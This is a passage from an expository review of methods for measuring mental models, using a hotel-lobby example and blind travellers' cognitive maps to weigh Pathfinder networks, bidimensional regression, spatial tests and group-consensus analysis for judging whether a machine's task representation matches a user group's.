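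Multidimensional scaling turns the matrix into a map. A program places a point for each item and moves the points until the distances between them fit the dissimilarities as closely as possible. In a common version, only the order has to fit, so pairs with higher dissimilarities end up farther apart. These answers fit on one line, with the door at 0, the south wall at 3, the desk at 5, the east wall at 9 and the lifts at 13. All ten distances are then in the right order. Stress, the measure of remaining misfit, would be zero, although that is easy to achieve with five points.

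The features lie along the line in the order in which she meets them because the researcher asked about a walk along a route. This isn't evidence that she thinks the lobby is straight or is unaware of where the lifts are relative to the door. A question about which places are closest together might have produced something more like the floor plan. With more items, the researcher also has to decide how many dimensions to use and what each one means, and two analysts may well disagree.

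Pathfinder produces a network instead of a map. It starts with a link between every pair and removes a link whenever a detour through other items is shorter. As Politowicz, Sato and colleagues (2022) explain in *Pathfinder Networks for Measuring Operator Mental Model Structure*, the length W of a path P with k links is

W(P) = (w₁ʳ + w₂ʳ + … + wₖʳ)^(1/r)

where each w is the dissimilarity on one link and r is a number that the analyst chooses. A further setting, q, limits how many links a detour may have. Most researchers let r be infinite, which makes the length of a path equal to its largest single link, and allow detours of any length.

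In the lobby, the direct link between the door and the desk is 2. The detour through the south wall has links of 1 and 0, so its length is 1 and the direct link is removed. All five links of 3 are also removed, because each has a detour with no link larger than 1. This leaves a chain from the door to the south wall, the desk, the east wall and then the lifts. The chain is the same as Machine B's graph, except that it shows the walls as points.

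If the researcher sets r to 1, however, the length of a path is the sum of its links. The detour from the door to the lifts is then 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 3, which is no shorter than the direct link, so the direct link stays. Machine B has no such link. The same ten answers can therefore support or undermine a claimed match, depending on r. A good reason to prefer an infinite r here is that it uses only the order of the dissimilarities, and nobody knows whether a 2 is twice a 1. But the researcher should choose r before comparing the result with any machine.

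Two networks can be compared by counting their links. If X is the number of links they share and T is the number of links in one network plus the number in the other, their similarity is X/(T − X), which ranges from 0 to 1. A second traveller might link the door to the south wall, the door to the lifts, the south wall to the desk, and the east wall to the lifts. Three of her four links match the first traveller's, and the two networks have eight links in total, so their similarity is 3/(8 − 3) = 0.6.

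People's judgements of how concepts are related can be inconsistent. Politowicz and colleagues had 48 students spend about four minutes reading slides about a fictitious autopilot, and half of the students saw extra details. The students then rated how related eight concepts were, judging each pair twice. On average, the two ratings differed for more than half of the pairs. The researchers also calculated each student's coherence, which is high when concepts rated as closely related to the same concept are also rated as closely related to each other. Average coherence was above the usual minimum in both groups, but 42% of the students with basic training and 21% of those with the extra details fell below it.

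The extra details changed the students' networks, which shared 5.2 links with the network the researchers expected, compared with 4.4 for students who hadn't read them. But the similarity score, which also counts the links two networks don't share, was 0.37 against 0.32, a difference that could be due to chance. On a ten-question true/false quiz, where guessing would earn 5, the groups averaged 6.3 and 5.3. Many of these students may not have had much of a mental model to measure. A traveller who has used a lobby for years should give more consistent answers, but researchers still need to ask her some questions twice so they can tell a mismatch with the machine from her ordinary inconsistency.

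### Do the methods agree?

*Measuring mental models* (Rowe and Cooke, 1995) tested four methods of eliciting mental models by how well each predicted people's performance at finding faults in a system. The methods were thinking aloud, drawing a diagram, rating the relatedness of 11 components, and a "laddering" interview, in which people listed the components and their connections from memory. Three of the four predicted performance. The laddering interview and the ratings each added predictive information that the other missed.

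This is a good argument for using both measures, but it is weaker evidence that either would detect a match between an AI's task representation and a user group's mental model. Faulty equipment has a correct wiring, whereas a lobby has no single correct organisation. People who know the equipment better should therefore find faults faster, and a test of almost any relevant knowledge might predict how fast they find them.

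*Evaluating shared mental model measures* tested whether different methods give the same answer. 192 students learned to play a flight combat game in pairs. Each student judged the same eight concepts, such as "find the enemy" and "avoid enemy fire", in three ways. They put the concepts in the order needed to complete a mission, rated how related every two concepts were, and rated how much each concept increased or decreased each of the others. For each method, the researchers calculated how similar the two partners' answers were. If all three methods measured the same thing, partners whose answers were similar by one method should have had similar answers by the others.

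The measures were mostly unrelated. The strongest correlation, between the relatedness ratings and the cause-and-effect ratings, had a magnitude of only 0.26, so one accounted for about 7% of the variation in the other. The order task was not significantly related to either. The correlations were even weaker when the researchers repeated the analysis with 18,240 pairs of students who had not played together.

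The disagreement came from the questions the students were asked, not from the formula used to compare partners. When the researchers applied two formulas to the same ratings, the results agreed much better than when they applied one formula to two kinds of rating. Two people can agree that finding the enemy and destroying the target are related without agreeing on which causes which. The students had only just learned the game, and the study measured how similar partners' mental models were, not what those models contained. Even so, the researchers cite three earlier comparisons that also found little convergent validity, or agreement between tests meant to measure the same thing.

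The method for testing a match has to fit the claim being made. Relatedness ratings can give evidence of whether users and a machine make the same distinctions, but the ratings have no direction, so they can't show what leads to what. Testing a claim about relations requires questions about sequence or connection. A machine that matches users on one kind of judgement may not match them on another.

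### How researchers choose a method for AI systems

In practice, people who study AI systems often choose a method for other reasons. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026) reviewed 88 studies that elicited people's mental models of AI systems. For each study, it recorded the definition of a mental model, the elicitation method, and the kind of mental model that method presupposed.

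Some studies evaluated people's understanding of a particular system, while others looked for lay theories about a whole class of systems, such as what people believe about chatbots in general. Researchers have traditionally distinguished functional models, which concern how a system behaves, from structural models, which concern how it works internally. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy found that many studies don't fit this distinction, because people also understand AI by analogy or as something like a person.

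They also found that the type of system and the habits of a research community influenced the choice of method more than any theory of mental models did. This was especially true of research on predictive and explainable AI and on self-driving or driver-assistance systems. A method may therefore be common in a field because colleagues use it, so its popularity is not evidence that it suits the question.

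In their workshop proposal, Sanchez, Yun and colleagues list methods including interviews, think-aloud, card sorting and prediction tests, in which people say in advance what a system will do. They warn that these methods make different assumptions about what a mental model is. Langan-Fox, Code and Langfield-Smith (2000) had already concluded in *Team mental models* that the best way to measure a team's mental models was unclear.

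Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy derive nine guidelines from their review to make the choice of method more deliberate and the results easier to compare. The 88 studies they reviewed elicited mental models of AI systems, not of tasks, so a designer who tests a claimed match with one of those studies' questionnaires may learn nothing about how people organise a lobby. She should also decide in advance whether she expects categories, a sequence or a layout, because a card sort can only produce categories.

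### What people can't report

All the methods so far depend on people's answers, and people may not know what guides their actions. Rouse and Morris collected examples of this. Air traffic controllers had difficulty describing their "picture" of the traffic. People who could predict the next values in a series of numbers found it hard to say how. Operators of an industrial process explained what they would do and then did something else, perhaps because they had described what they thought they should do. A cane user who follows a wall without thinking about it could easily fail to mention the wall in an interview.

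This objection applies less to similarity judgements, because people don't have to explain them. But people still make these judgements by answering an odd question while sitting down, rather than while doing something like finding a lift.

The alternative is to infer the mental model from what people do. In one experiment that Rouse and Morris describe, people who had practised controlling a system by hand were later better at monitoring an automatic version than people who had only practised monitoring. The first group did so without the feel of the control stick, so the experimenters inferred that the two groups had learned to rely on different information. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) similarly argues that records of computer game play can reveal players' mental models, in addition to what players consciously report.

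Researchers can even build a network from actions. Rowe, Cooke and colleagues (1996), in *Toward an Online Knowledge Assessment Methodology*, applied Pathfinder to the sequences of steps people took while looking for faults in aircraft electronics, and the networks distinguished good troubleshooters from poor ones. Researchers could do the same with the places a traveller touches or pauses at on her way through a lobby.

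Behaviour is an uncertain guide to a person's mental model because it also has other causes, such as the workload, stress and fatigue that Andrews and colleagues mention. Rouse and Morris argue that if a researcher assumes a flawed mental model and adjusts it until it reproduces someone's performance, she still can't conclude that the person has those flaws, because endlessly many other flawed models might fit as well. They think inference from behaviour works best when a task leaves people little choice about what to do, and that verbal methods work best when people work through a problem consciously. By that rule, an interview may be a reasonable way to study how a traveller plans a route but a poor way to study how she follows a wall.

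Suppose researchers watch the woman with the long cane reach the lifts by following the two walls on ten visits in a row. She may not know that she could cross the middle, or she may know the whole layout and prefer the walls because people leave suitcases on the open floor. Her route is the same in both cases, but the researchers might be able to tell them apart by stopping her at the door and asking her to point to the lifts.

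## How is a blind traveller's knowledge of a place tested?

Suppose the woman with the long cane stands at the lobby door, facing the reception desk, and a researcher asks her to point to the lifts. If she points about 37 degrees to the left, her knowledge of the lobby probably extends beyond the two walls she follows. Geographers and psychologists have many tests like this. *Techniques to Collect and Analyze the Cognitive Map Knowledge* (Kitchin and Jacobson, 1997) reviews them and considers which would suit blind and visually impaired people. It divides the tests into those for route knowledge and those for configurational knowledge.

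To show how the tests differ, suppose the lobby also has a bar in the north-west corner, and the north wall runs from the lifts to the bar.

### Tests of a route

The most direct test is to ask someone to walk the route again, perhaps in reverse. In a harder version, the researcher leads people along two or three straight stretches and asks them to return directly to the start. From the lifts, the woman could retrace her steps by following the same two walls, which takes only route knowledge. To go straight back to the door, she would have to work out a direction she has never walked. Kitchin and Jacobson value such tests because people move through a space, whereas with other tests a researcher may only be able to guess how someone would behave.

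A researcher can also ask about distances. She might call the distance from the door to the desk 100 and ask for the distance from the desk to the lifts on the same scale, where the right answer is 75. Kitchin and Jacobson think this demands a lot of mental scaling. They expect blind people to find it easier to say which of two distances is longer, or which of three places is farthest from the other two. They also see promise in asking people to reproduce a distance at full size, or to estimate it in units such as paces or travel time.

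The correct answer to a distance question depends on whether the researcher means straight-line or walking distance. The lifts are 25 metres from the door in a straight line and 35 metres along the walls. If the researcher means straight-line distance, a traveller who answers "35 metres" is wrong, even though she knows how far she has to walk. Kitchin and Jacobson cite a 1980 study in which visually impaired people had difficulty estimating straight-line distances but less difficulty with functional distance, which is roughly how far someone has to travel. In a 1993 study, however, visually impaired people estimated straight-line distances accurately within small spaces.

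Kitchin and Jacobson count pointing as a route test too, but what pointing measures depends on the target. The woman can point to the desk knowing only that the south wall leads there. To point to the lifts, she has to combine the lengths of two walls with the turn between them, which is configurational knowledge.

### Tests of a layout

Tests of configurational knowledge differ in how much the researcher supplies and how much the traveller has to produce.

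| Test | What the researcher supplies | What the traveller produces |
|---|---|---|
| Raised-line sketch | A blank sheet and a drawing tool | Every place, its position and a view from above |
| Placing points | A tactile sheet showing two places, and often a list of others | A position for each of the others |
| Model building | Labelled blocks, and strips for paths | An arrangement |
| Filling gaps | A tactile map with some places missing | The name of the place in each gap |
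| Recognition | Several finished layouts | A choice of the correct one |
| Crossing directions | The name of a target | The direction to it from three or more places |

Sketching can work as a test, even though it seems the least suitable one for someone who has never seen a map. She has to choose what to include, turn it into symbols and imagine the place from overhead, a view that people born blind have never had. Kitchin and Jacobson describe a 1992 study in which blind people sketched a university campus on a raised-line board before and after learning a tactile map of it. They refused at first, but with encouragement everyone drew the campus, and the drawings were remarkably accurate compared with the tactile map. A refusal to draw is therefore poor evidence that someone lacks the knowledge to do it.

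Placing points needs less drawing skill, and building a model needs none. In a 1978 study, ten students blind from birth and ten partially sighted students modelled their school with 22 wooden blocks, labelled in print and braille. Kitchin, Blades and Golledge (1997), in *Understanding spatial concepts at the geographic scale without the use of vision*, report that the students could model familiar routes with some accuracy. Kitchin and Jacobson expected recognition tests to work well too, because the traveller only has to feel several layouts and pick one, but they knew of no such study with blind people.

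Even these tests assume that a person can treat a small object on a table as a picture of a building. Only about 17% of the visually impaired people in two online surveys covering 40 countries had any experience of tactile maps, according to *International prevalence of tactile map usage* (2025). A poor score could therefore mean either that the traveller doesn't know the lobby or that she has never used a map. The researcher can avoid this problem by asking her to complete sentence frames such as "The ___ is next to the ___", which don't require a map.

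Finding a place from crossed directions doesn't require a map from the traveller either, because the researcher draws it. Suppose the woman points to the lifts from three places. From the desk she points due north and from the bar due east, both correctly, but from the door she points 30 degrees to the left instead of 37. The three lines form a triangle, and researchers usually take its centre as the place where she believes the lifts are. Here the centre is outside the hotel, two metres beyond the east wall. The method has turned one error of seven degrees into a belief she surely doesn't hold.

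### Scoring a remembered layout

A researcher needs to compare the traveller's sketch or model with the real place. Measuring how far each block is from its true position would be unfair, because a traveller may build a perfect model that is small, off-centre or upside down. Bidimensional regression allows for these differences. Kitchin (1993), in *Using bidimensional regression to analyse cognitive maps*, recommends it for measuring how closely where someone thinks things are matches where they really are.

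The method moves, turns and resizes the true layout until it fits the remembered one as closely as possible. If (X, Y) is the true position of a place, its predicted position in the remembered layout is (A′, B′):

A′ = α₁ + β₁X − β₂Y

B′ = α₂ + β₂X + β₁Y

The two α values shift the layout, and the two β values turn and resize it. The size changes by a factor of √(β₁² + β₂²), and the tangent of the angle of turn is β₂/β₁. If (A, B) is where the traveller actually put the place and (M_A, M_B) is the average of all her positions, the fit is

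R² = 1 − Σ[(A − A′)² + (B − B′)²] / Σ[(A − M_A)² + (B − M_B)²]

A perfect model has an R² of 1, whatever its size and whichever way round it is.

Suppose a traveller models the lobby at one centimetre to the metre and places everything correctly except the desk and the lifts, which she swaps. The best fit has β₁ = 0.64, β₂ = 0, α₁ = 3.6 and α₂ = 2.7.

| Place | True position | Her position | Predicted position | Squared error |
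|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (3.6, 2.7) | 20.25 |
| Desk | (20, 0) | (20, 15) | (16.4, 2.7) | 164.25 |
| Lifts | (20, 15) | (20, 0) | (16.4, 12.3) | 164.25 |
| Bar | (0, 15) | (0, 15) | (3.6, 12.3) | 20.25 |

The squared errors add up to 369. The squared distances of her four blocks from their average position add up to 625, so R² is 1 − 369/625, or 0.41.

That score is worse than it looks, because even random layouts fit to some extent once the method has turned and resized them. Thrash, Giannopoulos and Schinazi (2014) generated places at random in *Bidimensional regression* and found an average R² of about 0.10 with ten places and 0.03 with forty. The average for n random places is 1/(n − 1), or 0.33 for the four places in the lobby. A researcher can't learn much from this score with so few places, and most lobbies don't have enough.

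### Why the tests disagree

Kitchin and Jacobson found that different tests often give different results for the same person, even when the tests are similar. To find out why, Kitchin compared 13 tests of configurational knowledge in 1995, using six groups of people who each took four of the tests. He attributed the disagreement to differences in how much information the tests provide and how much they require. Some tests were also too abstract. For example, people found relative distances easier to estimate than absolute ones.

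In the lobby example, a traveller's score can depend on the test even though her knowledge is the same. Suppose she has never been to the bar. If the researcher hands her a block marked "bar", she has to put it somewhere, and her guess may ruin her score. If she makes a free sketch instead, she can leave the bar out, and the rest of the sketch may be perfect.

Bidimensional regression needs a remembered position for every true one, so researchers must decide how to handle places that a traveller leaves out. Filling each gap with whatever position fits best is misleading. When Thrash and colleagues did this for four places out of ten in random layouts, the average R² rose from 0.09 to 0.37, although there was no knowledge to measure. It is fairer to report omissions separately from errors of position. *Differences in Spatial Knowledge of Individuals With Blindness When Using Audiotactile Maps*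 (2018) similarly scores how much correct information a cognitive map includes as well as how precise it is.

Little is known about whether the tests are reliable, meaning whether the same person would give the same answers again. Kitchin and Jacobson found one study in which people sketched a place twice, a week apart, and the sketches were consistent. But they may have been consistent partly because people remembered their first sketch.

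The samples are also small. Several of the reviewed studies had six to eight blind participants, and one had two. The review recommends at least ten people per group, which is still few if travellers differ a lot from one another.

Their last complaint is that researchers mostly test people in artificial or very simple places, such as a table-top, a small maze or a short route with one or two turnings. Real places offer more information, including sounds, smells and wind, but also more obstacles, crowds and diversions. Lader, Nguyen and Newcombe (2025), in *Individual differences in navigation skill*, tested 94 sighted adults in a virtual campus, a virtual city and a real university corridor. People's overall scores in one place correlated only 0.35 to 0.38 with their scores in another. Scores on different tasks in the same place correlated more strongly than scores on the same task in different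 places. If this is also true of blind people, a test in a laboratory maze is only weak evidence of how well someone will know a hotel.

### Two studies that used several tests

Kitchin and Jacobson conclude that no single test is best and that researchers should use several that support one another. They cite as a good example a 1990 study by Passini, Proulx and Rainville, which compared people blind from birth, people who had lost their sight later, people with some remaining vision, and sighted people with and without blindfolds. Participants learned a complex maze, large enough to walk through, and took eight tests. These included reversing a route, combining routes, taking shortcuts, performing mental rotations, building models of the layout, and walking a layout they had learned from a model.

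The blind participants understood the geometry of the maze about as well as the sighted ones. Passini and colleagues attributed the remaining differences to distant cues and visual reference points that blind people can't use. Using more than one test makes the evidence stronger, because someone who is merely good with models would have no advantage when taking a shortcut on foot. The evidence is still limited, though, because a maze lacks the noise and suitcases of a lobby.

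Ottink, van Raalte and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive map formation through tactile map navigation*, used several tests on a much smaller space. Ten visually impaired people, seven of them impaired from birth, and ten sighted people explored a tactile map of 20 by 30 centimetres. A curtain hid the map from anyone who could see. They followed its streets with a finger and learned where five everyday items were by finding the way from one to another 40 times, which took between 17 and 50 minutes. They then did four tasks:

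- They estimated straight-line and path distances between the items, on a scale from 0 to 100.
- They imagined standing at one item and facing another, and pointed to the remaining three with a clock hand.
- They rebuilt all ten routes with Lego bricks.
- They showed where the five items belonged on a map without markings.

Both groups' distance estimates correlated strongly with the true distances. In both groups, the median participant built more than 60% of the route segments correctly, with lengths about 30% off. Their average error in placing the items was less than 20% of the largest possible error. Participants did much worse at pointing. Most chose the correct quarter of the circle more often than chance, but few had a good sense of direction. The groups did not differ significantly on any task, and Ottink and colleagues concluded that they had formed equally accurate cognitive maps.

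With ten people in each group, however, researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference. It is also unclear whether the tasks measured map-like knowledge. Ottink and colleagues treat good estimates of straight-line distance as a sign of it, but they note that straight-line and path distances were highly correlated on this map, so someone who knew only the paths would have done well at both. A participant could also have rebuilt a route by remembering how her hand had moved, because the bricks didn't require a change of scale. Participants did badly only at pointing, which was also the only task that required them to rotate the map mentally.

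The pointing task still seems to have measured something real, because the visually impaired participants who rated their sense of direction more highly made smaller pointing errors, with a correlation of −0.85. But most participants rated themselves as good navigators and had been willing to travel to the laboratory, so they may not represent blind people who rarely go out alone.

### Accuracy and usefulness

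Kitchin and Jacobson's most basic objection is that the tests compare a person's knowledge with another representation of the place, such as a floor plan or a set of straight-line distances, while what matters to the traveller is whether her knowledge gets her from one place to another. This objection would remain even if every test were reliable and they all gave consistent results.

Suppose a traveller knows the lobby only as a journey along its walls: 20 metres to the desk, 15 more to the lifts and 20 more to the bar. When a researcher gives her four blocks, she lays them out in a straight line, at 0, 20, 35 and 55 centimetres. Kitchin, Blades and Golledge describe knowledge much like this, which includes the order of places and their relative distances but not direction. Such knowledge is apparently common among commuters, who don't need directions but keep track of how much of the journey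 is left.

This traveller has every distance along the route right, and the walls guide her through the turns, so she can walk to any of the four places without a mistake. Yet her R² is 0.27, below the 0.33 that random guesses would average. The traveller who swapped the desk and the lifts scored 0.41, even though she will arrive at the wrong one when she heads for either.

Accurate knowledge of a place also doesn't guarantee that a blind traveller will reach her destination. She may know exactly where the lifts are and still miss them because she veers while crossing an open floor.

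Kitchin and Jacobson think the best test of usefulness is to watch people find their way through a real building, but the results are hard to interpret. A traveller who reaches the lifts may have remembered where they were, or she may have heard the chime. Either is enough for her, but a researcher studying her mental model needs to know which she relied on. Researchers use artificial mazes partly because they remove cues like the chime, but mazes are less realistic. A researcher could reduce this conflict by staying in the real lobby and changing one thing at a time, for example by silencing the chime or blocking the east wall with a luggage trolley.

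Kitchin and Jacobson defend the tests on the grounds that they reveal what people know and how accurate it is. One can then infer that more accurate knowledge is more useful. Results from Lader and colleagues give this inference some support. In both places where they measured how efficiently people found their way, those who did better also tended to build more accurate maps. But people could still get around even if their maps were inaccurate. In the virtual city, the average R² of the maps was only 0.23, while the average route was just 36% longer than the shortest one. Participants had travelled each of these routes once before, with markers to guide them, so many of them could probably find the way without knowing the layout. Accuracy therefore predicts usefulness to some extent, but a poor map doesn't show that a particular person will get lost.

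Accuracy has another drawback for a designer testing a claimed match, because the floor plan used as the scoring key is nearly the same as what Machine A stores. A high R² therefore shows that a traveller's knowledge resembles Machine A's grid, while a traveller with a low R² may simply organise the lobby differently. To test a match with Machine B, the researcher should score the same blocks against its graph by checking which places are next to each other. The traveller who laid her blocks in a line would then get a perfect score.

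People can also perform similarly well while attending to different things. Passini and Proulx (1988) compared people totally blind from birth with sighted people as they learned a 250-metre route through an unfamiliar university building. The blind group made more errors, but its overall performance compared favourably with that of the sighted group. About half of the blind participants' decisions along the route were ones that no sighted participant made, and each group ignored some features that were important to the other. A designer who knew only the error rates would have concluded that the two groups needed similar systems.

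### Three theories of blind people's spatial ability

Researchers have argued since the 1920s about whether someone can understand space without sight. Kitchin, Blades and Golledge set out three theories, following a classification from 1983.

Deficiency theory holds that people blind from birth can't develop a general understanding of space, because they have never had the visual experience it requires. Inefficiency theory holds that they can understand and mentally manipulate spatial relations, but that their knowledge is inferior because hearing and touch are poorer sources than vision. Difference theory holds that blind people have the same abilities as sighted people, and that any gap in performance comes from other causes, such as less access to information, less experience or more stress.

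Which theory is true matters for design. If deficiency theory were true, a machine that relied on configurational knowledge could not match anyone born blind, but if difference theory is true, it might match many people born blind once they had a good way to learn the layout.

The evidence is strongest against deficiency theory. The theory claims that something is impossible, so a few clear counterexamples can refute it. In the study by Passini and Proulx, a third of the participants who were blind from birth represented the route without errors and showed a general understanding of the building's layout. *Missing images* (2025), a recent review, also concludes that blindness from birth doesn't generally impair navigation or the mental representation of space. *Neural substrates of spatial processing and navigation in blindness* (2022), a meta-analysis of brain-imaging studies, identifies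 the main difference as the time and exploration blind people need to learn a space.

Deciding between inefficiency and difference is harder, because both allow for lower average scores. According to *Spatial memory and frames of reference* (2024), people blind from birth do about as well as sighted people on tasks that relate places to their own bodies, but worse on map-like tasks, especially in large spaces. *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting* (2026) likewise finds little difference in a room-sized space and more difficulty in a shopping centre or a city. In *Altered grid-like coding in early blind people* (2024), early-blind participants were as confident about their navigation as sighted ones, but they relied more on route strategies and did worse at path integration, or dead reckoning.

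The best way to separate the theories is to give everyone the same information. If difference theory is right, the gap should then close, as it apparently did when Ottink and colleagues gave both groups a tactile map. But sighted people rarely explore maps by touch, and the visually impaired participants who read braille learned the map faster than the sighted group did. Some of them may have had an advantage in touch that made up for a disadvantage elsewhere. Comparing ways of learning among blind people gives better support for difference theory. In the 2018 study of audiotactile maps, which combine touch with sound, blind people got to know an area more easily from such a map than by walking through it, so at least part of their usual difficulty must come from how the information reaches them.

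Difference theory seems closest to the evidence overall, although the results for large spaces and path integration could reflect some inefficiency. The gap between blind and sighted people may also change with age and experience. *The Topo-Speech sensory substitution system* (2023) describes newer models of how spatial understanding develops over a lifetime, including one in which blind people's early disadvantage never goes away.

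Sighted people's performance is still the standard in all three theories. Hersh, in *Route Learning by Blind and Partially Sighted People*, objects that researchers have looked for spatial impairments in blind people rather than for the approaches that suit them best. *Adults' spatial scaling of tactile maps* (2024) notes that early-blind people often perform as well as sighted people but tend to use words or remembered movements, while sighted and late-blind people tend to picture the layout.

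Blokland, van Loef and colleagues (2026), in *Wayfinding with Impaired Vision*, studied which cues, strategies and aids visually impaired people prefer, and a companion paper covers the views of orientation and mobility instructors. *Information contained in the cognitive maps of people with visual impairments* (2025) looks at which items people include in their cognitive maps of a city centre. Researchers can use a traveller's preference for a cue to decide what to test, but the preference doesn't prove that the traveller knows where the cue is.

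## Whose mental model is it, and how far does the group agree?

The tests described so far measure one traveller's knowledge. But the claim that a machine represents a lobby as blind travellers do is about a group, and it makes sense only if its members mentally organise the lobby in similar ways. If sighted people organise it that way too, we learn little from the claim about blind travellers in particular.

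### Blind travellers and their sighted companions

In *Just Let the Cane Hit It*, Williams, Galbraith and colleagues (2014) compared how blind and sighted people understand walking. Over more than a year, they ran two focus groups with 15 people in total and gathered diary entries from 30 visually impaired adults. They also watched six blind people find their way around a university campus, each with a sighted person they already knew.

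Blind and sighted people disagreed about what a cane is for. A cane user wants her cane to hit things, because she learns what is there from each contact. Sighted companions saw these contacts as collisions and tried to prevent them. They also assumed that open space is the easiest to cross, whereas cane users find it the hardest because it has no edges to follow. One participant said that "when you don't find boundaries then you lose all your direction". Companions treated walls, fences and the edges of lawns as hazards, although cane users rely on them to stay on course.

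These disagreements are about which things to distinguish and how to use them, so better wording wouldn't resolve them. A cane user distinguishes a wall, which she can follow, from a hole, which can hurt her. A companion who steers her away from both treats them as the same kind of thing, much as Machine A does when it adds a penalty to squares beside a wall.

The evidence from the campus walks is limited to six pairs. The companions' behaviour also shows how they thought a blind person should walk, which may differ from how they organise their own walks. Fear of letting a friend get hurt could have produced some of the steering. One pair did much better than the rest. A woman blind from birth found her own way by cues in her surroundings, and her mother stepped in only when necessary. A sighted person can apparently learn how a particular blind person travels, though this mother had had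 her daughter's whole life to practise.

### Differences among blind travellers

Blind people also differ among themselves on the points where cane users differ from sighted companions. Blokland and colleagues interviewed ten Dutch O&M instructors, who described a cane as a way to detect obstacles and a guide dog as a way to avoid them. A dog's handler moves more freely through open space, relying mainly on memory and sound. One instructor pointed out that the dog also leads the handler around obstacles she used to rely on to know where she was. In their companion study of eleven visually impaired travellers, most cane users followed walls, fences and the edges of lawns. People with guide dogs tended to use a cane only to check that they had arrived, for example by feeling for a reception desk.

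| | Sighted companion | Cane user | Guide-dog user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touching an object | A collision to prevent | Information about where she is | Rarer, because the dog goes around it |
| Open space | Easy | Hard | Easier than with a cane |
| Walls and grass edges | Hazards | Guides to follow | Mostly not followed |

On all three points, a guide-dog user may have more in common with the sighted companion than with the cane user. Guide-dog users and cane users also need different help after a navigation error. According to *How Context and User Behavior Affect Indoor Navigation Assistance for Blind People*, guide-dog users rarely had to recover from errors, because the dog kept to the right path even when an instruction came slightly late. Cane users recovered quickly in narrow corridors, where they could sweep the cane to find an opening, but they struggled in wide corridors and open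 spaces.

The amount of sight a person has left matters too. One traveller in the companion study, with 12–15% of normal vision, rarely mentioned hearing or touch when she described her route. But a percentage is a poor guide to how someone uses her sight. One instructor had known a client with 2% who ran races and another with 10% who didn't dare leave the house.

Instructors also noticed that people who lost their sight early were better at interpreting sounds and textures, while those who lost it late often had more elaborate cognitive maps, based on visual memories. Expertise can matter more than either. In *The Flexible Action System*, blind experts in echolocation, who find objects by clicking and listening for echoes, changed course to avoid an obstacle earlier than both blind and sighted beginners.

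In line with difference theory, *Navigating without vision* attributes many supposed effects of blindness to poor training, overprotective attitudes and poor access to information. If this is right, "blind people" is a bad definition of a user group, because two people with the same diagnosis may have learned to travel in very different ways.

### A hundred descriptions of mental maps

Hersh documents this variety much more broadly in *Mental Maps and the Use of Sensory Information*. Hersh interviewed 100 blind and partially sighted people, 20 each from France, Italy, Poland, Spain and the UK, and asked them to describe a route and a familiar room. Fifty-four described having a mental map or some other mental representation of space. Seventeen had a global representation, meaning they grasped a route or area as a whole.

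The descriptions differed widely. One person imagined streets as black lines on a white background. Another remembered kerbs and stairs "in my legs". A third could imagine either moving along the lines of a map or watching from above as a point traced the route. Some people had purely tactile representations, while others combined touch with sounds and smells. A few remembered what they had heard as plain information, such as "turn right at the fourth road", without the sound.

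Hersh proposes a preliminary classification of representations by the senses involved and by whether they are schematic or realistic, stationary or moving, and global or local. It also considers whether the person imagines being inside the map, above it or to one side. Even without counting the senses, this allows 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 combinations.

The counts don't measure how common each kind of representation is among blind people. Hersh selected people who had travelled alone and faced significant barriers, and aimed for variety rather than a representative sample. The interviews covered many other topics, and Hersh asked about mental maps more directly when people brought them up, so some of the other 46 may have had mental maps they didn't describe.

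This variety also doesn't rule out a shared mental model of the task. Someone who pictures the hotel lobby as black lines and someone who feels it in her legs could both know that the south wall leads to the desk and the east wall leads from there to the lifts. They would then make the same distinctions and know the same relations. The difference between global and local representations is more serious, because it affects which relations a person knows. One French participant without a global representation said they couldn't immediately tell whether there was a shorter route.

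Training can make people's mental models differ or agree. One Polish participant praised an instructor for teaching with parallel streets and compass directions. If ten blind travellers learned from that instructor, they might all organise a city in the same way, but their agreement would be evidence about the instructor's methods as much as about blindness.

### Testing for a group model

Interviews can suggest that a group has a common mental model, but testing this requires asking everyone the same questions. Suppose ten blind travellers each answer the ten odd-one-out questions about the lobby. Each traveller's answers produce a dissimilarity matrix with ten numbers, one for each pair of features. A researcher can correlate every traveller's numbers with every other traveller's, which gives 45 correlations with an average of, say, 0.60.

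This average could describe two very different groups. In a uniform group, every two travellers agree at 0.60. In a divided group, five travellers use canes and five have guide dogs, and each five share a different mental model. Travellers with the same aid agree at 0.90, and travellers with different aids agree at only 0.36, which also averages 0.60 over the 45 pairs.

Cultural consensus analysis can tell the two groups apart. Anthropologists developed it in the 1980s to work out what a community believes when nobody has an answer key. In its basic form, it assumes that there is one shared set of answers, and that each person knows a fraction d of them and guesses the rest. On a question with three options, two people then give the same answer with probability

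d₁d₂ + (1 − d₁d₂)/3

How often two people agree depends only on how well each knows the shared answers. If one knows 90% of them and the other 80%, they should agree on 81% of the questions. This no longer holds if the group is really two groups, because members of each agree with one another more than their knowledge of any single set of answers can explain.

To check this, the researcher calculates the eigenvalues of the correlation table, which measure how much of the agreement each independent pattern accounts for. A common rule is that the largest should be at least three times the second largest. In the uniform group, the two largest are 6.4 and 0.4, a ratio of 16. In the divided group, they are 6.4 and 2.8, a ratio of 2.3, so the group fails the test.

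Researchers usually call d a person's "competence", which is misleading here. If nine cane users and one guide-dog user take the test, the guide-dog user may score low because she travels differently, even if she knows the lobby perfectly.

If a group fails the test, the researcher can look for smaller groups inside it. Hierarchical clustering starts with each person alone and repeatedly joins the two most similar people or clusters. It would separate the cane users from the guide-dog users without any data on who used which aid. But it produces clusters even from random answers, so the researcher should check that the same clusters appear when people answer new questions.

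Kunkel and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Group-Specific Mental Models of Recommender Systems*, applied this method to card sorts from an online study of 170 people. The cards were about recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. Some people organised the cards as a procedure, and others around concepts. Some models were technical, while others treated the system as something like a person. Whether people used a procedure or concepts did not depend on which recommender they used, so researchers who assumed one mental model per product would have missed the difference. These were mental models of a system, but researchers could use the same method to find out whether blind travellers' models of a lobby divide by aid, by training or by something nobody had thought of.

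Sometimes even a small group is too varied for a single model, as were the nine people who followed the guide robot.

### The highest score a machine can reach

Disagreement within a group limits how well any machine can match it. If two travellers give different answers, a machine with a single representation of the lobby can't agree completely with both. For n people whose average correlation with one another is r, the highest average correlation that a machine can have with them is

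√(r + (1 − r)/n)

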